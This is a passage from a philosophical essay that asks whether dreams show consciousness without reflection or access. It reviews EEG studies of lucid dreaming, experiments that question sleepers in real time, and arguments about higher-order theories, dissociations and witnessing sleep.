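Even if further studies confirm the hot zone, they won't show that the rest of the brain is unnecessary for dreaming. A comparison of dreaming with dreamless sleep would miss a necessary area that was equally active in both. So a higher-order theorist could say that dreaming requires low but steady activity in the dlPFC, and that activity in the hot zone determines whether a sleeper dreams at a given moment. The recordings are compatible with this view but give no reason to believe it.

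### Whether access needs the dlPFC

Peter Fazekas and Georgina Nemeth criticised a different part of the argument in 2018, arguing that cognitive access takes several forms, some of which don't need the dlPFC. If they are right, dreamers could have access to what they experience even if their dlPFC is inactive.

The tiger dream shows why this is plausible. To run the right way, the woman needs the tiger's position to be available to whatever process chooses her route. She doesn't need to keep several facts in mind, compare them and notice that they conflict. The dlPFC is known to have a role in that kind of sustained thinking. If she lost only that ability, she could still escape from the tiger but would struggle to work out why there was a tiger in the house, and ordinary dreamers often have the same difficulty. *Phenomenal consciousness, access consciousness and self across waking and dreaming*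 (2018) proposes a similar middle position, in which access is weakened in dreams but not eliminated.

Sebastián could reply that he meant only the access that underlies report. This reply works better against Rosenthal than against Tye, who requires only that an experience be available for belief and behaviour. Choosing the stairs seems to meet that requirement.

Recordings of sleeping brains cannot show what the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is needed for, because they only measure how active it is. Lau and Passingham's masking experiment with awake participants has the same limitation.

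### Early studies of lucid dreamers

In 2009, Ursula Voss and colleagues trained six students in lucid dreaming and recorded lucid dreams from three of them. They found more gamma activity (around 40 Hz) over the front of the head than in ordinary REM sleep. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* gives the usual interpretation that the frontal lobes were active as in waking while areas further back still showed signs of REM sleep.

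In 2012, Martin Dresler and colleagues combined EEG with functional MRI. They obtained usable data from only one lucid dreamer, whose dlPFC, frontopolar cortex (at the very front of the brain) and parietal areas were more active in lucid dreams than in ordinary REM sleep. In their later study of the will, they described this as confirming that the dlPFC becomes more active in lucid dreams. The 2012 result was the best evidence for Sebastián's expectation, but we can't tell from one person what usually happens.

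In 2015, Elisa Filevich and colleagues compared people whose questionnaire answers suggested more or less lucidity in their dreams. The more lucid group had more grey matter in the frontopolar cortex, which is a different region from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC). The finding relates brain structure to people's tendency to have lucid dreams, but doesn't show what happens in the brain during one.

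Other researchers tried to produce lucidity by stimulating the brain, which could in principle show that frontal activity causes it. In 2013, Tadas Stumbrys and colleagues applied a weak direct current over the dlPFC of 19 people during REM sleep. The participants rated their dreams as more lucid, but the effect was small and occurred only in people who already had lucid dreams often. In 2014, Voss and colleagues applied alternating current to the front of the head in 27 people with no experience of lucid dreaming, and ratings of insight rose when the current alternated at 25 or 40 Hz. But they counted a dream as lucid if its ratings on the LuCiD scale were high compared with the study's other dreams, and they did not require an eye signal, so some of the dreamers may have had only slightly more insight than usual.

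In *The cognitive neuroscience of lucid dreaming* (2019), Baird, Mota-Rolim and Dresler himself concluded that most of the EEG studies were too small, that their results were mixed and that the imaging data were preliminary.

In 2022, Benjamin Baird and colleagues found that electrical spikes from the eye muscles could account for the extra 40 Hz activity in lucid dreams. These muscles produce a small spike just before each rapid eye movement. Electrodes at the front of the head pick it up, and it can look like gamma activity from the brain. Lucid dreamers move their eyes more than ordinary dreamers, and they also make deliberate eye signals.

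### Recordings from five laboratories

Demirel, Gott and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming*, tried to overcome both problems by pooling data from laboratories in the Netherlands, Germany, Brazil and the United States and removing the eye-muscle spikes. They kept 44 recordings from 26 people, one of whom contributed 13 nights. Five recordings had only six electrodes, 20 had 29, and 19 had 64 or 128.

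For each recording, Demirel and colleagues chose four periods of equal length: the lucid dream, an earlier and a later period of ordinary REM sleep, and quiet wakefulness with closed eyes. Lucid dreams tend to occur late in a session, so having two periods of ordinary REM sleep let the researchers check whether an apparent effect of lucidity was really an effect of the time of night.

They cleaned the recordings in three steps. First, they removed electrical noise from the mains and found faulty electrodes. Then they used a program to correct short stretches that differed from the cleanest parts of each recording. Finally, they used the electrodes near the eyes and heart to identify and subtract the patterns that eye movements and heartbeats leave in the EEG. The spikes were significantly weaker afterwards in every type of recording they tested, though some remained on the right side in the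 128-electrode recordings.

After cleaning, the recordings of lucid dreams looked very much like those of ordinary REM sleep. Power averaged over the six electrodes that all 44 recordings shared did not differ significantly between the two in any of six frequency bands. In the band that includes 40 Hz, the average was −29.34 decibels in lucid dreams and −29.34 and −29.43 in the two periods of ordinary REM sleep. In waking it was −24.83, nearly three times as much power. This is strong evidence against a large, general rise in 40 Hz activity during lucid dreams, though averaging over the whole head could hide a small frontal rise. The clear difference from waking is also evidence against the old suspicion that people who signal are awake.

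Demirel and colleagues then compared individual electrodes in the 19 recordings with the most electrodes and estimated where in the cortex the signals came from. Such estimates are uncertain because many patterns of brain activity can produce the same signal at the scalp. They used a standard model of the brain rather than scans of the participants' brains, so they made the estimates with two methods and compared the results.

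| Measure | Lucid dreams compared with earlier REM sleep | Lucid dreams compared with later REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 Hz at the scalp | Lower | No significant difference |
| 4–8 Hz at the scalp | Lower | Lower |
| 12–30 Hz, estimated in the cortex | No significant difference | Lower, with both methods |
| 30–36 Hz, estimated in the cortex | No significant difference | Higher, with one method |
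| Synchrony between areas at 8–12 Hz | Higher, with both methods | Higher, with one method |
| Synchrony between areas at 30–36 Hz | Higher, with one method | No significant difference |

Only the lower 4–8 Hz activity and the greater synchrony at 8–12 Hz appear in both columns, and the synchrony result is less consistent in the comparison with later REM sleep. If lucidity caused the other differences, we would expect to see them in both comparisons, though 19 recordings may be too few to detect them reliably. In PsyPost's *Lucid dreaming sparks complex brain connectivity rarely seen in sleep*, Demirel calls the study "almost entirely exploratory". Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the study involved four comparisons in each of six frequency bands and several kinds of analysis.

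The drop at 12–30 Hz was on the right side of the brain, in parietal areas that include the temporo-parietal junction. This junction combines signals from the senses and contributes to the feeling of being in one's own body. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects the dreamer reassessing whether the scene is real, because some researchers think activity in this band helps maintain the current state of mind. They say this idea still needs to be tested.

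The rise at 30–36 Hz is more relevant to the dlPFC, but its location is unclear. The paper's results section places it on the left side of the frontal lobe, while the abstract and discussion place it mainly in the left temporal lobe. The pooled recordings therefore give little support to the claim in *A narrative review on the neurobiology of lucid dreaming* that activity in this same band, in the dlPFC and the front of the prefrontal cortex, is a sign of lucidity.

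Demirel and colleagues also found that activity at 30–36 Hz rose around the first eye signal, from two seconds before it began to seven seconds after, in areas that included the right precuneus. The precuneus was also among the most active areas in Dresler's single case, and researchers link it to thinking about oneself. Because the rise began before the signal, it could come from realising that one is dreaming or from preparing to move one's eyes. Activity at 36–45 Hz rose too, mostly in left prefrontal areas. Demirel and colleagues think this second rise probably comes from the eye movements, since the signal falls within the period they analysed, although it resembles the recovery that Sebastián expected.

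The *Journal of Neuroscience* published the study in 2025. It removes much of the reason for thinking that the dlPFC becomes active again in lucid dreams, leaving mainly the scan of one person as evidence. It doesn't show that the dlPFC stays inactive, because EEG is not very good at locating activity. BrainFacts describes the evidence on which areas are especially active in lucid dreams as "still quite fuzzy", which seems right.

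### What a difference between lucid and ordinary dreams can show

Sebastián's argument from low dlPFC activity has a problem whether or not the dlPFC recovers in lucid dreams. If it does recover, its activity varies from one REM dream to another, so an average for REM sleep doesn't show how active it is in a particular ordinary dream. If it doesn't, lucid dreamers signal that they are dreaming while their dlPFC is no more active than in an ordinary dream. Their signals are reports, so either report doesn't need the dlPFC or the little activity that remains is enough. In that case, low dlPFC activity wouldn't show that ordinary dreamers lack the access that underlies report.

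Lau's original explanation of dreaming, by contrast, would be stronger if the dlPFC doesn't recover. He proposed that we dream because the dlPFC is underactive, and its apparent recovery counted against that. Rosenthal's theory is compatible with either result because it doesn't require a dreamer to know that she is dreaming.

Comparing brain recordings from dreams with and without lucidity can at most tell us about lucidity, not about which brain activity produces experience. Suppose a woman dreams of a tiger and sees it both before and after she realises that she is dreaming. The brain activity that allows her to see it is present in both periods, so subtracting one recording from the other removes it. If her dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) became more active when she realised she was dreaming, that would be a reason to connect this region with knowing that she is dreaming, but not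 with seeing the tiger.

The comparison is imperfect even as evidence about lucidity. Many lucid dreamers in the pooled recordings were carrying out tasks, such as flying, counting or clenching their hands, and their dreams may have been more vivid than ordinary ones. Demirel and colleagues also had no dream reports from the periods of ordinary REM sleep. Some of those periods may have been dreamless, so part of the difference could come from having an experience at all rather than from lucidity. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need recordings of three kinds of REM sleep from the same people: lucid dreams, ordinary dreams that they describe on waking, and periods from which they report no experience.

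## What sleepers' answers show about access during dreams

If access means that a content is available for report and action, asking a sleeper something and seeing whether she answers is a more direct test than recording her brain, which doesn't show whether she can use what she experiences. Several laboratories have tried this, and their results suggest that sleepers can sometimes respond to words from outside without being lucid. It is much less clear whether non-lucid dreamers could report on the dream itself, because live reports about dreams come mostly from lucid dreamers.

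### Sums and questions in lucid dreams

In 2021, Konkoly and colleagues tried to question 36 people during REM sleep in four laboratories. Most of the 22 Americans had little experience of lucid dreaming, the ten Germans had a lot, and all three Dutch participants had dreamed lucidly at least once. The French participant was a 20-year-old man with narcolepsy, a disorder in which people are very sleepy by day, enter REM sleep quickly and often have lucid dreams.

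Most of the questions were arithmetic problems, which people answered by how many times they moved their eyes left and right. An American heard "8 minus 6" and moved his eyes left and right twice. The Germans received their problems in Morse code, as flashes or tones. The French participant counted taps on his hand, told words apart and answered yes-or-no questions by tensing the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Three raters who didn't know the right answers judged the recordings along with an experimenter.

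The researchers asked 158 questions after a dreamer had signalled lucidity. They received 29 correct answers (18%), 5 wrong ones (3%) and 28 on which the raters couldn't agree (18%). The other 96 questions (61%) got no response. These averages hide a large difference between the French participant and everyone else:

| | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Unclear | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
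| French participant | 65 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| All others | 93 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 74 |

The others were given only sums, most of which had at least four possible answers. Guessing would have produced about three wrong answers for every right one, but they gave more right answers than wrong ones. It is much harder to believe that lucid dreamers signal automatically, as Stoneham suggests, when the signal is the answer to a sum they had never heard before. So some lucid dreamers can take in a question, work out the answer and report it, though the study doesn't show how many can.

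Konkoly and colleagues also looked at 379 questions asked in REM sleep when people neither signalled lucidity nor reported it afterwards. The sleepers answered one correctly and one incorrectly, gave unclear responses to 11, and didn't respond to the other 366. This is weak evidence that ordinary dreamers can't answer questions, because 347 of the questions were asked in the German laboratory, and most of its sums were hard even for lucid dreamers, who got only one of 54 right. A simpler task would be a fairer test of whether ordinary dreamers can answer.

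### Word decisions without lucidity

Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, used such a task with 27 people with narcolepsy, most of them frequent lucid dreamers, and 21 healthy people with little or no experience of lucid dreaming. In alternate minutes of daytime naps, participants heard a French word or a made-up word about every ten seconds. They were asked to smile three times for one kind and frown three times for the other. REM sleep weakens the facial muscles less than those of the limbs, so electrodes on the face can pick up small contractions. Participants began the task awake and continued after falling asleep if they could.

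In the table, the figures in brackets are response rates during the silent minutes. Accuracy is the median for people who responded at least three times, and guessing would give 50%. A dash means the researchers had too few responses or, for lucid REM sleep, that no healthy participant reported a lucid dream.

| | Healthy: responses | Healthy: accuracy | Narcolepsy: responses | Narcolepsy: accuracy |
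|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 78.8% (1.5%) | 94% | 86.1% (2.1%) | 88% |
| N1 | 22.2% (1.5%) | 83% | 64.2% (1.7%) | 84% |
| N2 | 4.7% (1.9%) | 85% | 20.3% (2.2%) | 72% |
| N3 | 0.2% (0.9%) | – | 5.7% (2.4%) | – |
| REM, not lucid | 6.5% (2.2%) | – | 34.2% (1.4%) | 73% |
| REM, lucid | – | – | 52.7% (6.0%) | 65% |

In non-lucid REM sleep, people with narcolepsy responded to about a third of the words and were usually right. When lucid, they responded more often but no more accurately. The evidence from healthy people is much weaker. They responded to 6.5% of the words in REM sleep but also made the same movements 2.2% of the time in silence, so perhaps a third of their responses had nothing to do with the words.

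Sleepers might have woken briefly to respond, so Türker and colleagues discarded every ten-second interval that contained a micro-arousal. They defined this as 3 to 15 seconds of alpha rhythm, together with a rise in chin muscle tone if the person was in REM sleep. The expert who scored the sleep stages couldn't see the recordings of smiling and frowning, and the person who looked for responses didn't know the sleep stage or whether a word had been playing.

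This check would have missed an awakening shorter than three seconds, and correct responses in non-lucid REM sleep typically came within a second and a half. Türker and colleagues found extra alpha and beta activity around the responses. They attribute it to preparing to move the face, because it was strongest at the front of the head, whereas micro-arousals typically show up at the back. The rest of the EEG still looked like sleep, but they accept that part of the brain may have been briefly awake.

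Some of the "non-lucid" responders may also have been lucid. Türker and colleagues classified each nap by what the person said afterward. When people had responded while asleep, they remembered doing so after 76% of the lucid naps but only 16% of the others. Someone who forgot smiling at words might also have forgotten knowing that she was dreaming. Some responses classified as lucid may also have come from non-lucid sleep, since one lucid moment was enough for all the REM sleep in a nap to count as lucid.

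### A second look at the same recordings

Xia, Hu and colleagues, including Türker, reanalysed these recordings in *How sleeping minds decide* (2026) and concluded that people do not make word decisions in N2 or non-lucid REM sleep. They used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence to a threshold. The model uses people's speed and accuracy to estimate how quickly the evidence builds up, how much of it they need, and how long they take to hear the word and move their face.

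In N1 and lucid REM sleep, people responded faster and more accurately to real words than to made-up ones. In lucid REM sleep, they accumulated evidence more slowly than when awake and required more of it before responding. They responded correctly to 77% of real words and 67% of made-up words. In N2 and non-lucid REM sleep, Xia and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two kinds of word in speed, accuracy or any of the model's estimates. They suggest that responses in these stages come from automatic movements or priming instead of real decisions.

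This conclusion is too strong. Suppose someone responds correctly to 73 of 100 real words and 73 of 100 made-up words, at the same speed. She must be telling the words apart even though her scores are equal, because random movements would be right only half the time. In the same analysis, healthy awake people scored 93% and 94%, and that difference wasn't reliable either.

Awake people respond faster to real words than to made-up ones, so the same pattern in sleepers is a better sign of a normal decision. Türker and colleagues had found it in each sleep stage they analysed. Xia and colleagues didn't find it in N2 or non-lucid REM sleep, but they say they had too few trials in those stages to tell whether the effect was absent or they had failed to detect it. Their result therefore doesn't refute the 2023 finding that non-lucid sleepers can tell real words from made-up ones in REM sleep, though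 that finding is based on 12 people with narcolepsy. Priming remains possible, since practice before sleep might have linked real words with smiling so closely that people no longer had to decide.

### Access to a word and access to the dream

Suppose the woman who dreams of the tiger takes part in this experiment. As she runs upstairs in the dream, the recording plays the word "table" and she smiles three times in her sleep. The word must have been available to whatever process determined the response. This doesn't show that she had the same access to the tiger. She may have heard the word as part of her dream, perhaps from a radio in her grandmother's kitchen, or her brain may have processed it separately while the dream went on.

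Sleepers seem to respond to stimuli they hear in their dreams, but also to stimuli without any sign of having dreamed about them. In Konkoly and colleagues' study, one Dutch participant heard the sums coming from something like a car radio. The French participant was at a party in his dream when he heard the questions, as if from the narrator of a film. He answered them and went back to the party. Konkoly and colleagues also describe a study by Mazza and colleagues of a patient with epilepsy, who received 20 painful pulses of heat on her hand during REM sleep. She moved her finger in response to 11 of them, as she had done when awake. There was no sign that she had dreamed about the pulses, and she didn't remember them afterwards.

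Türker and colleagues think their non-lucid responders were probably conscious of the words, though they leave the question open. Before a response, the responders' brain activity resembled that of lucid dreamers. Smiling at a word is also an unusual action, and the responses took over a second, much longer than automatic ones. This evidence makes it reasonable to think the responders were conscious of the words, but it doesn't show that any of them were dreaming at the time, let alone that they had access to their dreams.

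The responses are still a problem for Sebastián, whose view requires that the access underlying report be missing in ordinary REM sleep. If non-lucid sleepers can choose correctly between two agreed signals, they seem to have that access at least some of the time. He could reply that they have it only in short bursts, and the EEG data give this some support. In non-lucid REM sleep, brain activity was faster and more complex in the second before words that people responded to than before words they missed. In lucid REM sleep, it was fast and complex before both. Access might therefore return briefly when the word plays and be absent for most of the dream.

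But a sleeper's failure to respond is poor evidence that she lacks access to her dream. Even in lucid naps, people failed to respond to nearly half the words in REM sleep. A sleeper who doesn't hear a word can't respond to it, even if she clearly sees a tiger in her dream and can use what she sees.

### Signals about the dream itself

Ken Paller's laboratory at Northwestern University, one of the four in the 2021 study, has since asked people to report on their dreams while they are having them. In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues asked 13 lucid dreamers, four of them with narcolepsy, to open and close their eyes within the dream. They were asked to signal, mostly with patterns of sniffs or facial twitches, whether their dream eyes were open and whether they could see anything. Eleven of them sent a total of 150 signals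 during REM sleep.

People who signalled that their dream eyes were open then reported seeing something 21 times out of 24, compared with 13 times out of 25 when they signalled that their dream eyes were closed. The reports with closed eyes show that they evidently weren't just describing what normally happens when people close their eyes. These signals are much better evidence of access to dream content than the answer to a sum, because the dreamer has to consult the dream to give them.

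However, the task also makes people reflect, since "I can't see anything" is a report about one's own experience. One participant with narcolepsy kept seeing the same scene with their dream eyes closed and began to wonder, "was I really closing my eyes?" Lucid dreamers can also report what they are doing. In *Lucid dreaming of a prior virtual-reality experience with ego-transcendent qualities*, Morris, Elliott and colleagues (2025) asked four lucid dreamers to sniff twice when they began to relive a virtual-reality session in a dream and four times when they finished. Three had lucid dreams about the session.

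The same laboratory studied dreams closer to ordinary ones in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 20 people, nearly all of them frequent lucid dreamers. Each evening the participants worked on puzzles, each with its own soundtrack, until they had failed to solve four. The researchers then played the soundtracks of half the unsolved puzzles during REM sleep. They had asked participants to sniff at least twice if they heard a soundtrack and were working on its puzzle in the dream.

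The sounds influenced dreams even when people weren't lucid. Of the puzzles whose soundtracks the experimenters played, 7.8% appeared in non-lucid dreams and 24.6% in lucid ones. One non-lucid dreamer was catching fish in a river and felt they were working on something like a puzzle, possibly "the jungle one". SciTechDaily reports Konkoly's example of another non-lucid dreamer, who asked a dream character for help with the puzzle. The experimenters had suggested this before sleep, so the dreamer seems to have followed an instruction without realising they were dreaming. The man in LaBerge's eye-tracking study did something similar when he dreamed that he was practising the task.

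For six puzzles, people sniffed in response to the soundtrack but didn't describe the puzzle when they woke up. If they weren't lucid, these sniffs may be the live reports from ordinary dreams that researchers need, including reports of content they later forgot. But the paper doesn't report whether they were lucid when they sniffed. They may instead have sniffed because they recognised the sound, without dreaming about the puzzle.

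### How to question an ordinary dreamer

Lucid dreams provide the best evidence that people have experiences during sleep, because lucid dreamers can report them as they happen. To do so, a dreamer usually has to remember an instruction from waking life, realise that it now applies and turn her attention to the dream. The best evidence therefore comes from dreams in which access and reflection have returned, and more answers from lucid dreamers will not show what ordinary dreamers have access to.

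One German participant in the 2021 study answered correctly without being lucid. This person dreamed of lying in bed in the sleep laboratory, having to solve sums, and noticed that the lamp had been beeping for some time (the real lamp didn't beep). The dreamer worked out the answer, 3, and signalled it with eye movements. The signal appeared in the recording, and the answer was correct because the sum was 5 minus 2. The participant said afterwards, "I am not aware that I am dreaming," and thought the sum had been 6 minus 3. This is probably the one correct answer among the 379 non-lucid questions. It is only one case, but it suggests that someone can reason in a dream and report the result while taking the dream to be real.

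A better experiment would get answers about the dream from people who aren't lucid. Researchers could train people to respond to a soft tone by smiling if there is an animal nearby and frowning if there isn't, until they do it almost without thinking, and then play the tone during REM sleep. Since the tone would always be the same, the right answer would depend only on the dream. The question would also be about the scene rather than the dreamer's mind, so the woman could smile because of the tiger without reflecting that she was seeing it.

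The researchers would wake her right afterwards and ask what she had been dreaming and whether she had known she was dreaming. Türker and colleagues suggest adding a second question during sleep, such as whether the sleeper knows that the words come from outside. This would help identify lucid dreamers, but it might also make people lucid, so it should come after the question about the animal. The training could also make people lucid, because those who spend days checking their surroundings may start to question them in their dreams.

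Smiles would be convincing if they were much more common during dreams that people later said contained an animal. Since people can misremember their dreams, the researchers should also compare the smiles with activity in the visual cortex, which Horikawa and colleagues used to predict what people would report seeing at sleep onset.

None of the studies above clearly shows people responding to dream content without reported lucidity. The signals about seeing came from lucid dreamers. Türker and colleagues obtained responses without reported lucidity, but to words from outside the dream. They mention that some of the movements in the silent minutes may have been responses to words that people dreamed they heard, but nobody knows whether any were.

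If non-lucid dreamers could reliably signal that there was an animal in the dream, Sebastián could no longer say that ordinary dreamers lack the access that underlies report. They would still be having experiences without knowing they were dreaming. If they didn't respond, we would learn much less, because they might have had full access to the animal but not heard the tone.

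## What a dissociation in dreams can prove about consciousness

Suppose that some ordinary dreams, like the one about the tiger, really are vivid, unreflective and uncontrolled. It follows at once that people can have experiences without reflecting on them at the time. That refutes any theory on which experience requires explicit reflection, but none of the main theories discussed so far requires this. To refute one of those, the argument has to be longer:

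1. The woman has a visual experience of the tiger.
2. While she has it, she completely lacks a certain capacity.
3. According to the theory, visual experience consists partly in having or using that very capacity.
4. If so, nobody can have a visual experience without the capacity, whether asleep or awake.
5. So the theory is false.

We have granted step 1, but a defender of the theory can still question steps 2, 3 and 4.

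The lack of control proves less than the lack of reflection, because none of these theories says that experience consists partly in controlling what happens. The closest is enactivism, which holds that people perceive by exploring their surroundings with their bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dreams, an enactivist can reply that dreams lack the detail and stability of waking perception because the sleeper isn't interacting with her surroundings. But that dispute is about movements of the real body, so it isn't affected by whether the dreamer can control events in the dream, such as by turning a tiger into a cat.

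### Absent, weakened or unused

A dreamer who isn't reflecting may still be able to reflect, just as someone reading an English novel may be able to speak Portuguese. A woman might be terrified in a dream without reflecting on her fear, and her sister, in the dream, might ask how she feels. If the woman has only been too busy to reflect, she can answer "terrified" straight away. If her capacity to reflect is weakened, she may start to answer and lose track of the question. If it is absent, she can't form any thought about her fear, however often her sister asks. But if nobody asks her during the dream, her report of it will be the same in all three cases.

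Dreams that become lucid suggest that the capacity for self-reflection is often present but unused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* quotes someone who dreamed of crawling along a pavement in a dangerous part of San Francisco. The dreamer wondered why they couldn't walk and whether other people could, became frightened, remembered always walking upright in that city, and concluded that this must be a dream. They reasoned well even before becoming lucid, and the odd situation seems to have prompted them to use an ability they already had. Their brain activity may also have changed shortly beforehand, but we can't tell from the report.

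Revonsuo argues that any part of the brain we don't use in dreaming can't be necessary for experience. That is right, but a part that is less active than in waking, as the dlPFC is in REM sleep, may still be in use.

The difference between absent and unused capacities matters most for dispositional higher-order theories such as Peter Carruthers's, on which an experience only has to be *available* to cause a higher-order thought about itself to be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains that this avoids a problem for theories like Rosenthal's. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of trees, cars, buildings and people all at once. Rosenthal's theory requires her to have a huge number of higher-order thoughts, or a few immensely complicated ones, while the dispositional theory requires only that each part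 of the view could cause one.

If the woman had no higher-order thoughts during her dream, not even unconscious ones, that would refute Rosenthal's theory, because it requires an actual higher-order thought and we have granted that she experiences the tiger. Carruthers's theory could still be true, because her visual state might have caused such a thought if her sister had asked what she could see. To refute his theory, researchers would have to show that the visual state could not have caused one. Sebastián exempts Carruthers's theory because mindreading might not need the access that underlies report. But even if mindreading does need that access, the theory allows for a dreamer who has it and doesn't use it.

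A defender of the dispositional theory could also argue that the woman's experience may still be disposed to cause a higher-order thought, but that sleep stops the thought from forming. In the same way, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. This argument would protect the theory from any evidence about dreams. But if nothing that could happen in the dream would produce the thought, it is hard to see in what sense the experience is available to cause it.

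Rosenthal objects that just being disposed to have a thought doesn't make anyone aware of anything. One reply, which goes back to Dennett, is that people know wild zebras don't wear overcoats even if they have never thought about it. The reply works for knowledge but is less convincing for experience. Knowing about zebras doesn't feel like anything until the question comes up, whereas the woman's fear feels like something while she is running.

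Dreams can't settle this disagreement. Rosenthal (2026) points out in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* that an unconscious thought and a mere disposition to have one would seem exactly the same to the person, so we have to judge the two theories by their other implications. Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories, though he still prefers the dispositional kind to Rosenthal's. Unused capacities also matter for Michael Tye's theory, which only requires an experience to be available for belief and behaviour. Even if the woman forms no beliefs about the kitchen tiles she sees, she may still be able to.

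### The capacity that a theory requires

Even the complete loss of a capacity counts against a theory only if the theory requires that capacity. Rosenthal's theory requires only a simple thought such as "I am seeing a tiger", not the ability to monitor and assess one's own thinking. He also argues that such monitoring can occur without higher-order awareness. People sometimes give up on a problem, and the solution suddenly comes to them later. He infers that they kept thinking about it and monitoring which thoughts were relevant, without being aware of doing so.

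His 2026 article also makes his theory easier to test, because he writes that higher-order awareness "almost certainly would occur in the prefrontal cortex". The prefrontal cortex covers much more than the dlPFC, including the medial areas Weisberg suggested, so low activity in the dlPFC alone still wouldn't refute him. But if someone had vivid dreams without a working prefrontal cortex, he could no longer easily reply that the higher-order thoughts occur elsewhere.

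Uriah Kriegel's theory has to be tested differently, because it holds that people are always aware of their own conscious states, though usually only faintly and at the edge of attention. Rocco Gennaro objects that this awareness is hard to find in someone absorbed in assembling a bookcase or watching a film. A dreamer running from a tiger is at least as absorbed. But if people can't agree whether they have this faint awareness while awake, their memories of dreams are unlikely to settle the question.

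### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists learn which abilities depend on one another by studying what people lose after brain damage. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could still repeat a short string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. This single dissociation could mean only that forming lasting memories is more demanding, so damage to a memory system that serves both abilities affects it first. A later patient, K.F., made this explanation unlikely, because he could repeat only one or two digits but learned lists of words normally. Together, the two cases are a double dissociation.

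Ordinary dreams provide at most a single dissociation, experience without lucidity, and it too may have a mundane explanation. For example, experience and lucidity might draw on the same resource in the brain, with experience needing at least 30 units of it and lucidity at least 70 (the numbers are invented).

| | Units available | Experience (needs 30) | Lucidity (needs 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sleep without experience | 20 | No | No |
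| Ordinary REM sleep | 50 | Yes | No |
| Lucid REM sleep | 80 | Yes | Yes |

If experience needs 30 units of a resource and lucidity needs 70, a woman with 50 units sees a tiger in her dream without knowing that she is dreaming, even though both abilities depend on the same resource. Lucidity without experience is impossible in this example, because anyone with 70 units has more than the 30 that experience needs.

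The example is compatible with the claim that people can have experiences without being lucid. The woman does so in ordinary REM sleep, and one genuine case is enough to prove the claim, so a double dissociation isn't required. But the example undermines the stronger claim that experience and reflection are different kinds of process. The shared resource might be the ability to form higher-order thoughts, where "I am seeing a tiger" takes 30 units and "I am dreaming" takes 70. Rosenthal's theory would then be true, and ordinary dreams would be no different from how they are now.

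Showing even a single dissociation requires a good test of what is missing. *How to operationalise consciousness* (2020) describes how the need for such a test arose in research on perception without awareness. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow pressed on people's fingers twice, with slightly different force, and asked which pressure was greater. People guessed correctly more often than chance, even when they felt they had no basis for an answer. They may have been faintly aware of the difference but not confident enough to say so, so their correct guesses don't prove that they perceived it without awareness.

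No existing test detects every trace of awareness, so none can rule out awareness that goes undetected. Nor can any test show that a dreamer has lost the capacity to reflect, because none detects every trace of that capacity in someone who is asleep.

### Awareness without a dream

If someone could reflect without having any experience, experience and reflection couldn't be related as they are in the numerical example. Some experienced meditators describe a state that looks like this, which they call "witnessing" sleep. They say they are aware of being asleep but have no images, no particular thoughts and no sense of self. The philosopher Evan Thompson discusses this state, also known as lucid dreamless sleep, in his work on Indian and Buddhist philosophy. In one Indian view, dreamless sleep is itself a peaceful kind of awareness, and some sleepers are also aware of being in it.

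Windt, Nielsen and Thompson, in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), define dreaming as the experience of being present in a scene. Any other experience during sleep therefore counts as dreamless, including isolated images, thoughts and bodily sensations. They would add witnessing if researchers could rigorously establish its existence. Windt also suggests, as further kinds of dreamless experience, lucid dreams without imagery, white dreams, and a form of insomnia in which people feel awake while they are asleep. Someone with this insomnia may be reflecting on her own state and getting it wrong, like a dreamer who wonders whether she is dreaming and decides she isn't.

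However, witnessing doesn't supply the missing half of the double dissociation. Windt and colleagues classify it as an experience, and meditators can say what it is like. It is awareness without a dream, not awareness without experience. At most it completes a different double dissociation:

| | Dream scene | Awareness of one's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dream | Yes | No |
| Witnessing | No | Yes |

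If the reports are accurate, people can have either a dream scene or the awareness of being asleep without the other. This would rule out a version of the numerical example in which 30 units produce a dream scene and 70 add the awareness of being asleep. It would not settle whether all experience, including witnessing, depends on higher-order thoughts.

Meta-awareness may never occur without experience. It is explicit, and being explicitly aware of something seems to be an experience. Rosenthal has a further reason for thinking so. He holds that a higher-order thought is enough for an experience even if the state it is about doesn't exist. His example is dental patients who feel pain although the relevant nerves are destroyed. Their fear, together with the noise and vibration of the drill, makes them think they are in pain. Once they learn that the nerves are dead, they feel only the vibration.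 Critics reply that such patients may be vividly imagining pain. Unconscious monitoring, like the kind that may help people solve problems, could occur without experience, but then it isn't meta-awareness.

It is also unclear whether witnessing is lucid. Adriana Alcaraz-Sánchez raises the question in the title of a 2024 paper, "Is Lucid Dreamless Sleep Really Lucid?" One reason for doubt is that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes witnessing as a non-conceptual awareness of sleep, and someone who isn't using any concepts can't be thinking "I am asleep". Perhaps meditators make that judgement only when they describe the state after waking. If so, witnessing may be another example of experience without meta-awareness.

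Witnessing would also be hard to record. To signal with her eyes, a sleeper would have to remember an instruction and decide to move, so she would no longer be free of particular thoughts. Herrero, Corfdir and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep*, used such signals with seven people who often become aware during sleep. They recorded three lucid dreams, two episodes of sleep paralysis, two out-of-body experiences and three false awakenings, but no lucid dreamless sleep. People in the recorded states typically experience a body or surroundings, so the recordings aren't evidence of awareness without content. They also don't suggest a single EEG pattern to look for, because both episodes of sleep paralysis differed significantly from the same person's ordinary REM sleep, while none of the three lucid dreams did.

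### From dreamers to other minds

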